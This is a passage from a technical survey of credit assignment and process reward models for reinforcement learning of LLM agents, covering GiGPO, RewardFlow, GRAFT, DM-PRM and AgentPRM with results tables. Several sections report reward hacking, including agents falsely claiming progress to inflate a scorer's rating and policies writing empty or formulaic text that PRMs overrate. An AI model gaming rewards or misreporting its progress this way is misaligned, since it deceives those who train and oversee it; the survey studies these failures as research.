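Any algorithm that expects step rewards can then use $\hat{r}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the predicted total reward of a policy $\pi$ is, up to a constant factor, at most

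$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of trajectories and $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. The coverage term $C(\pi)$ is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often the policy that collected the data does. Under these conditions, learning from totals needs at most a polynomial factor in $H$ more data than learning from step rewards.

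Earlier analyses often used a ratio for whole trajectories, which can be exponentially larger than the ratio for each step. Suppose a task has ten steps, the best policy always takes an action that appears half the time in the data, and earlier actions don't affect later states. The ratio is then 2 for each step but $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ for the whole trajectory.

A reward model could fit the totals despite large errors at individual steps if those errors cancel out. The proof shows why this does little harm. If many different beginnings and endings meet in the same state, a model whose errors vary among the beginnings will get many of the combined totals wrong. The errors of a model that fits the totals must therefore be nearly constant for a given state, and they cancel for other policies too. So the model predicts the total reward of a new policy well, although the rewards it assigns to individual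 steps can still be wrong.

This result helps LLM agents less than the formula suggests. If the state contains the entire history, the last state identifies the trajectory, and the coverage term in the ten-step example is again 1,024. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this for language models that treat each token as an action. In environments such as ALFWorld, the true step rewards are also zero until the end, so they contain the same information as the outcome reward. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether an agent learns faster from Q-values or from advantages, both of which developers compute from outcomes.

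It also assumes a fixed dataset. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that collect their own data. They prove a similar near-equivalence if some fixed distribution of states and actions covers all the policies in question well. Their algorithm has to fit rewards and values together, because an agent that fits a reward model first and then uses it to explore can get stuck where it gathers no useful data.

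The near-equivalence doesn't hold for every problem. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks with $d$ reward parameters. With step rewards, known algorithms need about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy on these tasks, but with outcome rewards alone, the number of episodes any algorithm needs grows exponentially with $d$.

### Choosing a policy to measure progress

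The theorem about advantages holds for any policy $\mu$, but it can't be used to choose one that helps an agent learn. If $\mu$ fails from every state, its advantages are zero until the last step, where the advantage is the outcome reward, so using these advantages as rewards is the same as using the outcome reward alone.

Jia and colleagues show that, when advantages are estimated, the possible loss grows with the episode's length and the estimation error. It also grows if the states used to measure that error poorly represent the agent's later behaviour. In self-training, each update can move the agent further from the PRM's training data. The result also assumes that some algorithm comes close to maximising the estimated rewards, but does not guarantee that PPO or any other practical method will.

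The cancellation also limits what accurate advantages can contribute. Suppose an agent receives the outcome reward plus $\alpha$ times the advantage of each step. In a predictable environment, its return from step $t$ is

$$R + \alpha \sum_{k=t}^{T} A^{\mu}(s_k,a_k) = (1+\alpha)R - \alpha V^{\mu}(s_t)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the action at step $t$. It can make updates more or less noisy, but on average they point in the same direction as with the outcome reward alone.

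Setlur and colleagues avoid this limit by crediting each action only with its own progress. Their update gives an action the weight

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\mu$ is a separate policy, the **prover**. The prover completes partial solutions, and its change in success rate from before a step to after it is the step's progress. A **process advantage verifier (PAV)** is a PRM that estimates this progress.

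If the prover is the same as the trained policy, the weight becomes $(1+\alpha)Q^{\pi}$ minus a term that is the same for all actions, so again the average direction doesn't change. A very weak prover fails whether it starts before or after almost any step, and a very strong one succeeds from either point, so both give scores near zero. For example, a strong prover can still solve a problem after the model restates the question, so that step gets no credit. A useful step also gets little credit if the prover can succeed without it.

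The paper recommends **best-of-K** provers, which make $K$ attempts from the current step and succeed if any of them is right:

$$Q^{\mu}(s,a) = 1 - \big(1 - Q^{\pi}(s,a)\big)^K$$

This is also the expected value of the hard label used in mathematics with $K$ continuations. It is an accurate value for a stronger policy, although it looks biased upward as an estimate of the policy's own Q-value. The best $K$ depends on how often the trained policy succeeds. The table shows the difference in Q-value between a better and a worse step.

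| Policy's chance of success after each step | Gap for the policy itself | Gap with $K=4$ | Gap with $K=32$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| 1% and 3% | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.35 |

With 32 attempts, the prover almost always succeeds after either step in the first row, so its success rate barely differs between them. In the second row, the difference is clear only with that many attempts.

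A theorem in the paper describes a useful prover more generally. For small updates with exact values, the policy's average improvement is at least proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\operatorname{Var}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\big]\Big] + \mathbb{E}_s\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\mu}(s,a)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)\big]$$

The first term is large if the prover distinguishes the actions that the policy tends to take. The second is negative if the prover and the policy disagree about which actions are good. On the results page, the agent's own advantages are ±0.25. If the prover scores the better action +0.2 and the worse one −0.2, the terms are 0.04 and 0.05, which total 0.09. If it reverses the two scores, the second term becomes −0.05, the total is −0.01, and the theorem no longer guarantees improvement. Neither term measures the prover's strength, so a weaker prover can help a stronger policy.

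Crediting each action with its own progress changes what the agent learns, but it gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. In the two-step example, a policy that acts well in both states has Q-values of 1 for going to $b$ and 2/3 for going to $c$. The prover's advantages add 0 and $\alpha/2$, so the total is higher for $c$, the worse choice, whenever $\alpha$ exceeds 2/3. Setlur and colleagues cite the shaping theorem to support their formula, but that theorem applies to rewards that the agent sums over an episode. Their RL experiments used $\alpha = 5$ and $\alpha = 3$, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experimental results rather than from the theorem.

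### Results in mathematics

These results, first released in 2024, come from tests of Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. Beam search with the combined score was 8 to 10 percentage points more accurate than using an ORM to choose among complete solutions. Part of that gain comes from searching step by step, so a beam search that used only $Q^{\pi}$ is a better comparison. With the 9-billion-parameter model, that search needed about eight times as much computation to match the accuracy of the combined score.

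A prover of medium strength worked best, as the theory predicts. For the smallest model, the best-of-4 prover beat both the best-of-2 and best-of-32 provers. The 27-billion-parameter model gained more from the 9-billion-parameter prover than from a prover of its own size.

In reinforcement learning, the 2-billion-parameter model reached 25.8% accuracy, about seven points more than with outcome rewards alone, and it matched the final accuracy of outcome-only training in about a sixth of the training steps. The 9-billion-parameter model reached 55.7%, about six points more, and matched outcome-only training in about a fifth of the steps. The smallest model was the best prover for both, even though the policies being trained soon outperformed it. Results differed by less than 0.3 points across three runs.

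For the smaller model, the RL run with progress rewards used less than half the computation of an equally accurate run without them. This excludes the computation used to prepare the PAV. The PAV's training set for each base policy had over 300,000 partial solutions with 20 continuations each, or about six million in total.

In the same experiments, when the step rewards were the starting policy's Q-values, the training reward kept rising while accuracy on test problems collapsed. When they were the prover's Q-values, the model learned to begin every answer with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM" and often went on to give a wrong answer. Restating the question barely changes a strong prover's already high chance of success, so the step earns a large Q-value but almost no advantage.

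This resembles the shopping agent's pointless clicks, although the cause may differ. Q-values and advantages give the same result when an update weights every possible action by its score. In practice, training samples only a few actions, so a high Q-value can reinforce whichever action the model happened to try. Setlur and colleagues therefore say that advantages reduce noise.

### Xi's advantage loss

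Xi and colleagues took up the idea for agents. They argue that a PRM that predicts only future success makes a search exploit promising states too much and explore too little. Their PRM, $M_\phi$, still outputs a value for each step, but it trains with a second loss on the change in value between consecutive steps. If $e_t = M_\phi(s_t,a_t) - \hat{Q}_t$ is the PRM's error on the label for step $t$, the combined loss is the average of

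$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e_t^{\,2} + \beta\,(e_t - e_{t-1})^2$$

with $\beta = 1$. Scores that are 0.1 too high at every step incur no penalty from the second term. Errors that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 incur 0.04 per step.

This could improve the ranking of candidate actions. Two candidates in the same state follow the same previous step, so if the error on each is close to the error on that step, the two errors are close to each other and barely affect the comparison.

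The labels may weaken the effect, however. Xi and colleagues compute them with GAE, and without discounting, the published formulas imply

$$\hat{Q}_t - \hat{Q}_{t-1} = (1-\lambda)\big(\hat{Q}_t - M_\phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\big)$$

The term in brackets on the right is the GAE estimate of the advantage. With the paper's $\lambda = 0.95$, the second loss trains the PRM to reproduce only 5% of this estimate. In the shoe example with an inaccurate critic, the estimated advantage of selecting the colour is 0.49, but the label rises by only about 0.02, from 0.966 to 0.990. As written, the loss mostly discourages abrupt changes in score. The code may use the full GAE advantages instead.

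In the ablation with Qwen2.5-3B, removing the second loss made the PRM worse at guiding a beam search and at choosing among complete attempts. The paper shows the drop only in a chart. Its test sets have 90 to 100 tasks, so a drop of a few points could be chance. The ablation supports using the loss to train a PRM that ranks actions and attempts. It doesn't test advantages as rewards, and neither do the PPO runs, because they used only the PRM's score for the final step.

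### Absolute and relative training losses

Choudhury tested whether a PRM learns better from values or from comparisons. The absolute version predicts each action's average return with a cross-entropy loss. For the relative version, he looked for states in which the agent had tried several actions and paired those whose estimated Q-values differed by at least a set margin. The PRM then trained on each pair of a better action $a_1$ and a worse action $a_2$ with the loss

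$$-\log \sigma\big(Q_\phi(s,a_1) - Q_\phi(s,a_2)\big)$$

Comparisons may be easier to learn, because the PRM doesn't have to judge how promising the whole situation is. Yet agents trained with the two PRMs had similar success rates in ALFWorld. Choudhury attributes this to the relative loss having less data. It can't use a state that occurs only once, and few states recurred, even in 70,000 episodes.

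If so, each comparison may be more informative, with the smaller dataset cancelling out this benefit. But the results would also tie if the choice of loss made no difference. A test with equally large datasets could distinguish the two explanations. Either way, the tie doesn't contradict the theory, because Choudhury's agent uses the PRM only to rank responses in the same state. The relative PRM would be unsuitable as a summed reward because, like the preference-trained model of Zhai and colleagues, it learns only how actions in the same state compare.

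A further experiment comes closer to measuring progress with a prover. Choudhury had a reference policy $\mu$ that solved 65% of ALFWorld tasks, and added its advantage to the PRM's training target:

$$0.5\,Q^{\pi}(s,a) + 0.5\,A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

Because $\mu$ differs from the trained policy, this can change how actions rank even within one state. With only 10,000 episodes to estimate $Q^{\pi}$, training on the ordinary target was unstable, and the success rate fell from 64% to 32% before it recovered. With the combined target, the success rate rose steadily to 82%, well above the reference policy's.

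The comparison favours the combined target because the estimate of $A^{\mu}$ used about 70,000 further episodes from the reference policy. Choudhury attributes the stability to this larger sample. The experiment therefore shows that data from an existing agent can stabilise a noisy PRM, but not whether using that data to estimate advantages works better than using it to estimate Q-values.

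## Pooling outcomes across trajectories that reach the same state

Online reinforcement learning already produces several attempts at each task. GRPO compares only their final scores, but the agent often reaches the same web page or room in different attempts and takes different actions there. These shared states make it possible to compare actions without a trained PRM, a critic or extra continuations.

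Because full histories rarely repeat, the methods below match the situation in the environment and ignore most of how the agent got there.

### Comparing returns at a shared state

Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, introduced the simplest version, **GiGPO**. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent makes eight attempts at a task from the same starting point.
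2. A lookup table collects all steps taken in the same environment state, including repeat visits within one attempt.
3. Each step gets its discounted return $G_t$, with $\gamma = 0.95$.
4. Subtracting the average return of all steps in that state gives the step advantage $A^S$. One version also divides by the standard deviation.
5. The agent trains on the sum of this step advantage and GRPO's trajectory-level advantage $A^E$:

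$$A(a_t) = A^{E}(\tau) + \omega\, A^{S}(a_t), \qquad \omega = 1$$

In the paper's WebShop example, one attempt opens the wrong item on a results page, goes back, opens the right one and succeeds. Another attempt clicks "next page" and fails. With discounting, "next page" ranks lowest, and the right item ranks above the wrong one because the reward came sooner after it.

GiGPO's return is a discounted propagated-outcome label. Its baseline is new because it averages returns from the same state instead of the same task. This average estimates the value of that state.

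The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5 models, in percent, averaged over three runs. The GiGPO row is for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Training | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 54.4 | 51.5 | 80.4 | 68.7 |
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

The gains over GRPO range from 9 to 13 points. The extra calculations add about half a second to each update, which otherwise takes six minutes.

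In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the distinct states occurred at least twice in a group of attempts. Early in training, many of these repeats came from agents going in circles, and over a fifth of the states had ten or more visits. By the end, most states had six to eight visits, because all eight attempts followed much the same route. If every attempt also takes the same action in a state, the group has no other actions to compare it with.

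### When a later mistake hides a good action

GiGPO still scores an action by the outcome of the attempt it belongs to. If an agent opens the right product and then buys it in the wrong colour, opening the product gets a return of zero. A group of eight attempts provides only a few returns per state to average out this noise.

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* that, early in ALFWorld training, about 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress towards the goal, while about 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

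Feng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RewardFlow*, use the other attempts to correct this. Their method, first released in March 2026 and since revised, joins all attempts at a task into one graph:

1. Each distinct state becomes a node, and each valid action becomes an arrow to the state it led to.
2. A backward search from the successful endings finds the shortest distance $d(s)$ from each node to a success.
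3. Each node gets the potential $\Phi(s) = \gamma^{\,d(s)}$ with $\gamma = 0.9$, or zero if no path in the graph reaches a success.
4. An action from $s$ to $s'$ earns the reward $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$.
5. As in GiGPO, the method compares rewards within each state and adds the result to the trajectory-level advantage.

Suppose two attempts at the sneaker task reach the same results page, and only a perfect purchase counts as success. The first attempt opens the rubber pair and buys it without selecting the colour, so it fails. The second opens the leather pair, returns to the search page, repeats the search, opens the rubber pair, selects the colour and buys it.

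| State | Steps to success in the graph | Potential |
|---|---|---|
| Leather pair's page | 5 | 0.59 |
| Search page | 4 | 0.66 |
| Results page | 3 | 0.73 |
| Rubber pair's page | 2 | 0.81 |
| Rubber pair's page, colour selected | 1 | 0.90 |
| Perfect purchase | 0 | 1.00 |
| Purchase without the colour | no path | 0.00 |

The failed attempt never got beyond the rubber pair's page, but the other attempt shows that success was two steps away. Opening the rubber pair therefore receives 0.81 − 0.73 = +0.08, even in the failed attempt. The next table compares the three choices made on the results page, with $\gamma = 0.9$ for both methods and no division by the standard deviation.

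| Choice on the results page | GiGPO return | GiGPO advantage | RewardFlow reward | RewardFlow advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed attempt opens the rubber pair | 0.00 | −0.47 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| Successful attempt opens the leather pair | 0.59 | +0.12 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Successful attempt later opens the rubber pair | 0.81 | +0.34 | +0.08 | +0.07 |

GiGPO rewards the detour and penalises the good choice that preceded a mistake. RewardFlow gives both openings of the rubber pair the same credit. Both methods give the mistake itself, buying without the colour, an advantage of −0.45 relative to the other action on that page.

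### A max-backup label on a graph

With binary rewards, the potential of the state an action leads to equals that action's max-backup Q label, which is $\gamma^k$ for a success $k$ steps later. The leather pair, for example, gets 0.59 in both the graph and the tree. Unlike a tree, which keeps its branches separate, a graph can join the start of one attempt to the end of another, so it can find a route that no single attempt followed. It also doesn't require restoring states.

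The label keeps its optimism too, since it ignores how often the agent manages to follow the best route.

When the reward is a difference in potential, all actions in a state share the same $\Phi(s)$, so subtracting the state's average reward removes that term and only $\Phi(s')$ affects the ranking. The guarantee for summed differences in value doesn't cover these normalised comparisons, and Feng, Han and colleagues limit their result about such sums to the raw rewards.

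**GraphGPO** (Cheng and colleagues, May 2026) is nearly the same method. It scores an action by the shortest remaining distance to success, counting the action itself, and compares scores within a state. A dead end counts as one step farther away than the most distant state that can still reach the goal. This softens the penalty so that the agent keeps exploring.

### How much the graph adds

The table gives success rates in percent from the main RewardFlow experiments. Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, uses vision-language versions of the models.

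| Model | Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | GRPO | 49.5 | 45.1 | – |
| 1.5B | GiGPO | 50.8 | 60.7 | – |
| 1.5B | RewardFlow | 62.8 | 66.4 | – |
| 3B | GRPO | 49.2 | 49.0 | 22.9 |
| 3B | GiGPO | 64.6 | 62.0 | 19.8 |
| 3B | RewardFlow | 75.5 | 62.7 | 49.5 |
| 7B | GRPO | 70.6 | 65.1 | 26.0 |
| 7B | GiGPO | 80.7 | 70.6 | 37.8 |
| 7B | RewardFlow | 84.6 | 74.7 | 67.4 |

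In a separate comparison on ALFWorld with the 1.5B model, RewardFlow reached 62.8% and GRPO alone reached 50.0%. Adding step scores from existing reward models or a prompted language model didn't help GRPO, and the best of these combinations reached 48.4%.

GiGPO scored 50.8% in ALFWorld in these runs, compared with 86.1% in its own paper. The runs used 100 updates instead of 150 and allowed 25 turns per episode instead of 50. When Feng, Han and colleagues adopted GiGPO's original settings, its score with the 1.5B model rose to 74.2%, still below the published figure. RewardFlow reached 76.8%, so its lead shrank from 12 points to under 3. In Sokoban with the 3B model, the lead fell from 30 points to 3 when both methods trained on four times as many episodes. Much of RewardFlow's advantage therefore seems to be faster learning.

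A controlled comparison separates the effect of RewardFlow's graph-based reward from the effect of how it prepares states. With the 3B model in ALFWorld, GiGPO scored 75.2%, GiGPO with RewardFlow's state matching and invalid-action filter scored 78.6%, and RewardFlow itself scored 82.8%. The 4.2-point difference between the last two is the best estimate of what the graph-based reward contributes, but it amounts to about five of the 128 test tasks, and each method had only one training run.

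Another experiment suggests how much such runs can vary. RewardFlow should reduce to GRPO when the weight of the step advantage is set to zero, but this version scored 59.4%, compared with 49.2% for GRPO in the main table. The reported spreads don't include this variation because they come from repeated tests of the same trained model.

Using the step advantage alone gave only 7.0%. GiGPO also did much worse without its trajectory-level term, so in both methods the step credit can only supplement the copied outcome.

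### Maximum or average

RewardFlow's appendices compare three ways of sending reward backward through the graph. The maximum gives the shortest-path potential, and the mean averages over the states that follow a node. Personalised PageRank, a method for ranking the nodes of a network, spreads reward by a random walk.

| Backup rule | ALFWorld, 1.5B | Sokoban, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.8 | 49.5 |
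| Mean | 62.5 | 33.6 |
| Personalised PageRank | 52.3 | 35.2 |

This comparison isolates the backup rule better than the label comparison in *QLASS* does, because both the maximum and the mean include a discount. The two tie in ALFWorld, and the maximum scores 16 points higher in Sokoban.

The mean in this test is not the policy's average, however. Its update also includes the node's own current potential, but at convergence that term drops out, which leaves

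$$\Phi(s) = \frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{s'} \Phi(s')$$

for a node with $n$ distinct successors. Each successor counts once, whether the agent went there once or 20 times. The result is the value of an agent that picks at random among the observed successors. In Sokoban, where many moves lead away from the solution or push a box into a corner, such an agent would do much worse than the trained one. That may explain part of the gap.

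Yao, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Definition*, weight actions by how often the agent took them. Their method, **GRAFT**, builds the same kind of graph and solves the mean Bellman equation on it:

$$V(s) = \sum_{a} \hat{\pi}(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s,a)\; \gamma\, V(s')$$

Here $\hat{\pi}$ and $\hat{P}$ are the observed frequencies of actions and of their results. The advantage of a step is $\gamma V(s') - V(s)$, and GRAFT combines these advantages over several later steps in a version of GAE.

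In the sneaker graph, this rule gives the rubber pair's page a value of 0.41, because one of the two visits ended in a bad purchase. The results page has a value of 0.32 and the leather pair's page 0.26. Opening the rubber pair then has a one-step advantage of +0.04, and opening the leather pair has one of −0.09. The good action in the failed attempt still gets positive credit, so in this example pooling the attempts is enough without taking a maximum.

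GRAFT proves that in a predictable environment its one-step credit has, on average, no larger squared error than the credit of GiGPO or GRPO, because $V(s')$ averages over what the policy does next instead of relying on a single attempt's outcome. But the proof uses the policy's true values, and values estimated from eight attempts are noisy. The proof also measures error against the policy's own advantage, which a backup that takes the maximum doesn't try to estimate, so it doesn't show which backup trains a better agent. The paper reports better results than GRPO and recent agent RL methods.

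### Deciding when two states match

All these methods depend on recognising repeated states, but the environment's text can be misleading. For example, after an ALFWorld agent has cleaned an apple, the next observation may mention only that it is carrying an apple. If this state were merged with that of an agent holding a dirty apple, the graph would contain a route to success that skips the cleaning. Methods that take a maximum are especially vulnerable to such errors because they follow the shortest path in the graph, even if that path is impossible in the environment.

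RewardFlow therefore uses different rules for each environment:

- **ALFWorld:** the observation, plus what the agent carries, whether it has cleaned, heated or cooled the object, and how many objects it has already placed.
- **WebShop:** the page, plus the options selected so far.
- **Sokoban:** the exact board.
- **Web search:** retrieved text, with two results treated as one state if their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9.

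The method also discards invalid actions in ALFWorld, since the reply "Nothing happens" would otherwise connect unrelated situations. Removing the extra information about states cut the 3B model's success rate from 75.5% to 53.9%, and keeping invalid actions cut it to 60.2%. Both drops are much larger than the 4.2 points attributed to the graph-based reward.

For search tasks, accuracy stayed between 43.8% and 45.0% for similarity thresholds from 0.80 to 1.00, so looser matching brought no clear benefit over the strictest setting.

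Hand-written rules make the method harder to use in new environments. In one test, a language model wrote the ALFWorld matching code without seeing the original. Among actions that either version gave a nonzero reward, the two agreed exactly 78% of the time, compared with 34% for raw text.

Even careful rules for matching states can omit something that affects the outcome. An agent on a results page at step 2 has more steps left than one on the same page at step 14 of 15. An agent that has already seen where the mug is has better prospects than one entering the same kitchen for the first time. Zhang states that comparing logged actions reveals their effect only if the matched state includes everything that influences both the choice of action and the result. He constructs two hypothetical worlds with identical text, actions and rewards in which an action's true effect is +1/2 in one and −1/2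 in the other, so no one could tell them apart by collecting more data of the same kind.

Some tasks have few useful matches between trajectories. In mathematics with a Python tool, RewardFlow merged only identical histories. Its accuracy on MATH-500 was 62.8%, compared with 62.3% for GRPO, and it was less accurate than GRPO on two sets of competition problems and more accurate on a third.

### Chance and groups without a success

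Like other max-backup labels, shortest-path potentials overvalue states from which success depends on chance. For the product that is in stock a quarter of the time, the state before the purchase has a potential of 0.9 but a true value of 0.225. An action leading to this state would score higher than one leading to a state with guaranteed success two steps away, which has a potential of 0.81. GRAFT's observed frequencies would correct the error given enough attempts. ALFWorld, WebShop and Sokoban are predictable, so we can't tell from tests there how much the error matters.

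A more common problem is that every attempt in a group fails. All potentials and the trajectory-level advantage are then zero, so the group gives GiGPO and RewardFlow no training signal about the task, apart from penalties for invalid actions. But if every attempt succeeds, the rewards from the graph still favour shorter routes.

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens at the start of training. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on several long tasks, 96.5% of attempts failed and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Human annotators and a language model judged that 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts carried a useful signal. This is far above the 22% that Cheng and colleagues counted as progress, partly because *TRCA* uses a broader definition that includes any validly executed action. To use these actions, *TRCA* scores steps against checklists that a language model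 writes for each type of task before training. A step gains credit for revealing relevant information or meeting a requirement and loses credit for being invalid.

### Asking a decision model about each step

*Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (Fan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces DM-PRM, a method that gets step credit from outside the group of attempts. It uses Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes/no questions with probabilities. Jev receives the task, a log of the attempt and the final outcome, then estimates the probability $p_t$ that each step $t$ made progress. The team neither trains Jev nor gives it labelled steps.

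The step credit is the score relative to all steps in the group's attempts, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$c_t = \frac{p_t - \mu}{\max(\sigma,\, 0.1)}, \qquad A_t = A_t^{\text{RL}} + w\, c_t$$

The term $A_t^{\text{RL}}$ can come from GRPO, GiGPO or GraphGPO. Unlike the terms from those methods, the new term can be informative when every attempt in a group fails, which happened in 9 of 16 ALFWorld groups and 14 of 16 WebShop groups in the first round. In one failed kitchen task, opening the fridge and taking the potato scored high, while actions that had no effect scored near zero.

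The table shows success rates for Qwen2.5-1.5B after 150 updates, before and after adding the step credit. The tests used 420 episodes in each ALFWorld setting and 500 in WebShop.

| Base method | ALFWorld, seen rooms | ALFWorld, unseen rooms | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.3 → 90.0 | 63.7 → 92.9 | 59.1 → 72.2 |
| GiGPO | 86.3 → 91.3 | 86.6 → 93.5 | 66.1 → 69.6 |
| GraphGPO | 88.6 → 94.0 | 88.3 → 93.6 | 73.8 → 75.9 |

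The gain is 13 to 29 points over GRPO but only 2 to 7 points over the methods that already pool outcomes, so the two sources of credit partly overlap. GRPO with the step credit also learned faster. It reached 80% in ALFWorld after 70 updates, while GiGPO needed 120 and GRPO alone never reached it. Scoring cost less than 20 dollars per run.

An untrained WebShop agent usually buys the wrong product, so its purchases score below its searches. Using one average as the baseline for all steps taught the agent to browse and avoid buying. For WebShop, the team therefore compared each step only with steps of the same kind, such as purchases with other purchases, and lowered $w$ from 1 to 0.3.

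The source of the scores also mattered. In an ablation stopped after 60 updates, with one run per version, GRPO alone solved 37.1% of tasks in seen rooms, while GRPO with the decision model's credit solved 72.1%. With a simple rule that rewarded every valid, effective and non-repeated step, the agent solved 11.4%. It exploited the rule by looking around and checking its inventory, which counted as effective actions but did not advance the task.

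These results don't show that asking a model divides up an outcome better, because the decision model also contributes its own knowledge of kitchens and shops, and the ALFWorld question spells out what counts as progress. Both benchmarks had been public for years, and nobody outside the company knows whether the model trained on them. The credit can also change which policy is best, because it rewards each step separately and isn't a difference in potential. With GiGPO, the credit lowered success on two-object placement tasks from 81.1% to 67.8%, possibly because returning for the second object can look like a repeated step.

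Fixed scorers can also fail badly when the agent changes. Feng, Han and colleagues tried Web-Shepherd, a PRM for web agents, as a reward source in WebShop. The average score it gave rose from 0.19 to 0.91 during training, while the agent's success rate fell from 3.9% to 0.6%. The scorer's input included the agent's thoughts and actions but not the earlier pages, and the agent had begun to describe progress that it hadn't made. DM-PRM's log includes what the environment returned after each action, which makes it harder for an agent to raise its score with false claims of progress.

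## Repeated rounds of self-training and the ageing of step values

A Q-value is specific to one policy, so it goes out of date when training changes that policy. In the earlier example, action A succeeds in 25% of attempts and action B always leads to a reward of 0.6, so averaged labels correctly favour B. If the agent later learns to succeed in 70% of attempts after choosing A, A becomes the better choice, but a PRM trained on the old labels still scores A at about 0.25 and steers the agent away from it.

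The agent also reaches different states. An agent that used to buy any product it opened may now read descriptions and compare products, so the PRM must score histories unlike any in its training data. Both problems come from policy drift, the growing gap between the agent and the policy that produced the PRM's data.

### How optimisation finds a PRM's errors

Choosing the highest-scoring action leads to the maximisation bias described earlier, because overrated actions tend to score highest. If the candidates are equally good and the PRM's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the top score is on average about 0.06 too high with two candidates and about 0.18 too high with 16.

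Training against the PRM goes further, because it makes overrated actions more common. If training maximises the PRM's score $Q_\phi$ under the drift penalty described earlier, with weight $\beta$ and the previous policy $\pi_{i-1}$ as the reference, the best solution for a single choice of action is

$$\pi_i(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{i-1}(a \mid s)\; e^{\,Q_\phi(s,a)/\beta}$$

Suppose the shopping agent has opened a product page and only a perfect purchase counts as success. Most of its actions on that page lead to success 60% of the time, and the PRM correctly scores them at 0.6. In 1% of cases, the agent buys at once and falsely writes that it has checked every requirement. These purchases always fail, but the PRM scores them at 0.9 because confident text usually accompanied good purchases in its training data. With $\beta = 0.1$, one update multiplies the odds of this action by $e^{3}$,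 or about 20.

| Stage of training | Chance of the overrated action | Average PRM score | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 0.60 | 59% |
| After one update | 17% | 0.65 | 50% |
| After a second update with the same PRM | 80% | 0.84 | 12% |
| After a second update with a retrained PRM | 0.05% | 0.60 | 60% |

If the PRM stays fixed, the average score it gives rises while the agent gets worse, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the PRM helps because the agent now often takes actions that the old PRM overrated, so the new one has enough examples to learn that they fail.

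More data at the start could also have prevented the error. If the training set contains 100 visits to pages like this one, there is a 37% chance that it includes no example of the rare action. With 700 visits, the chance is below 0.1%.

In mathematics, the gap between PRM score and success can become very large. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained policies on PRM scores alone. The policies scored above 0.9 with less than 4% of answers correct. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained against a PRM with human labels learned to write empty or nonsensical responses that the PRM scored highly. Replacing the human labels with machine-generated ones stopped this, but the policy then put its whole solution into a single long step, which also scored too highly.

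### Choudhury's AgentPRM

Choudhury's AgentPRM, from February 2025, limits the ageing of step values by alternating between the PRM and the agent. Each round works as follows:

1. The current policy attempts the training tasks, several times each, so that some situations recur.
2. A lookup table groups the episodes that take the same action in the same state. The average of their discounted returns, rescaled to between 0 and 1, becomes the label.
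3. The PRM trains on these labels.
4. The policy trains against the PRM while staying close to its previous version.

The label averages outcomes without requiring earlier states to be restored. Choudhury found it much simpler than Monte Carlo tree search because the episodes can run in parallel. But many of the averages include few returns. His version of ALFWorld has 3,257 training games, so 10,000 episodes provide only about three attempts per game. Once these attempts diverge, each average includes a single return, so the label is just the discounted outcome of that episode.

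The PRM's soft cross-entropy loss accepts fractional labels, so a step labelled 0.25 trains the PRM to predict 0.25 instead of counting as a failure.

The policy then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_\phi(s,a)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi(a\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{i-1}(a\mid s)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ contains states from the recorded episodes and the KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the previous one. In practice, Choudhury uses online DPO on pairs of new responses to a recorded state, which the PRM ranks. This stage needs no environment steps, because the PRM scores the responses without executing them.

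Many training pipelines penalize the policy for drifting from the original fine-tuned model. Choudhury penalizes drift from the previous round's policy instead, because that policy produced the PRM's training data and the PRM is most reliable near it. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves within a round but allows it to move much further over several rounds.

### Three rounds in ALFWorld

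Choudhury used Llama-3.2-3B for both the agent and the PRM. The table shows success rates on 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks, with at most 30 actions per task. In best-of-16 mode, the agent proposes 16 actions at each turn and executes the one with the highest PRM score.

| Policy | Success alone (%) | Success with best-of-16 (%) | Actions per task, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 64.9 | 67.9 | 14.9 |
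| After round 1 | 73.9 | 84.3 | 14.0 |
| After round 2 | 85.8 | 88.8 | 12.6 |
| After round 3 | 88.1 | 91.0 | 12.7 |

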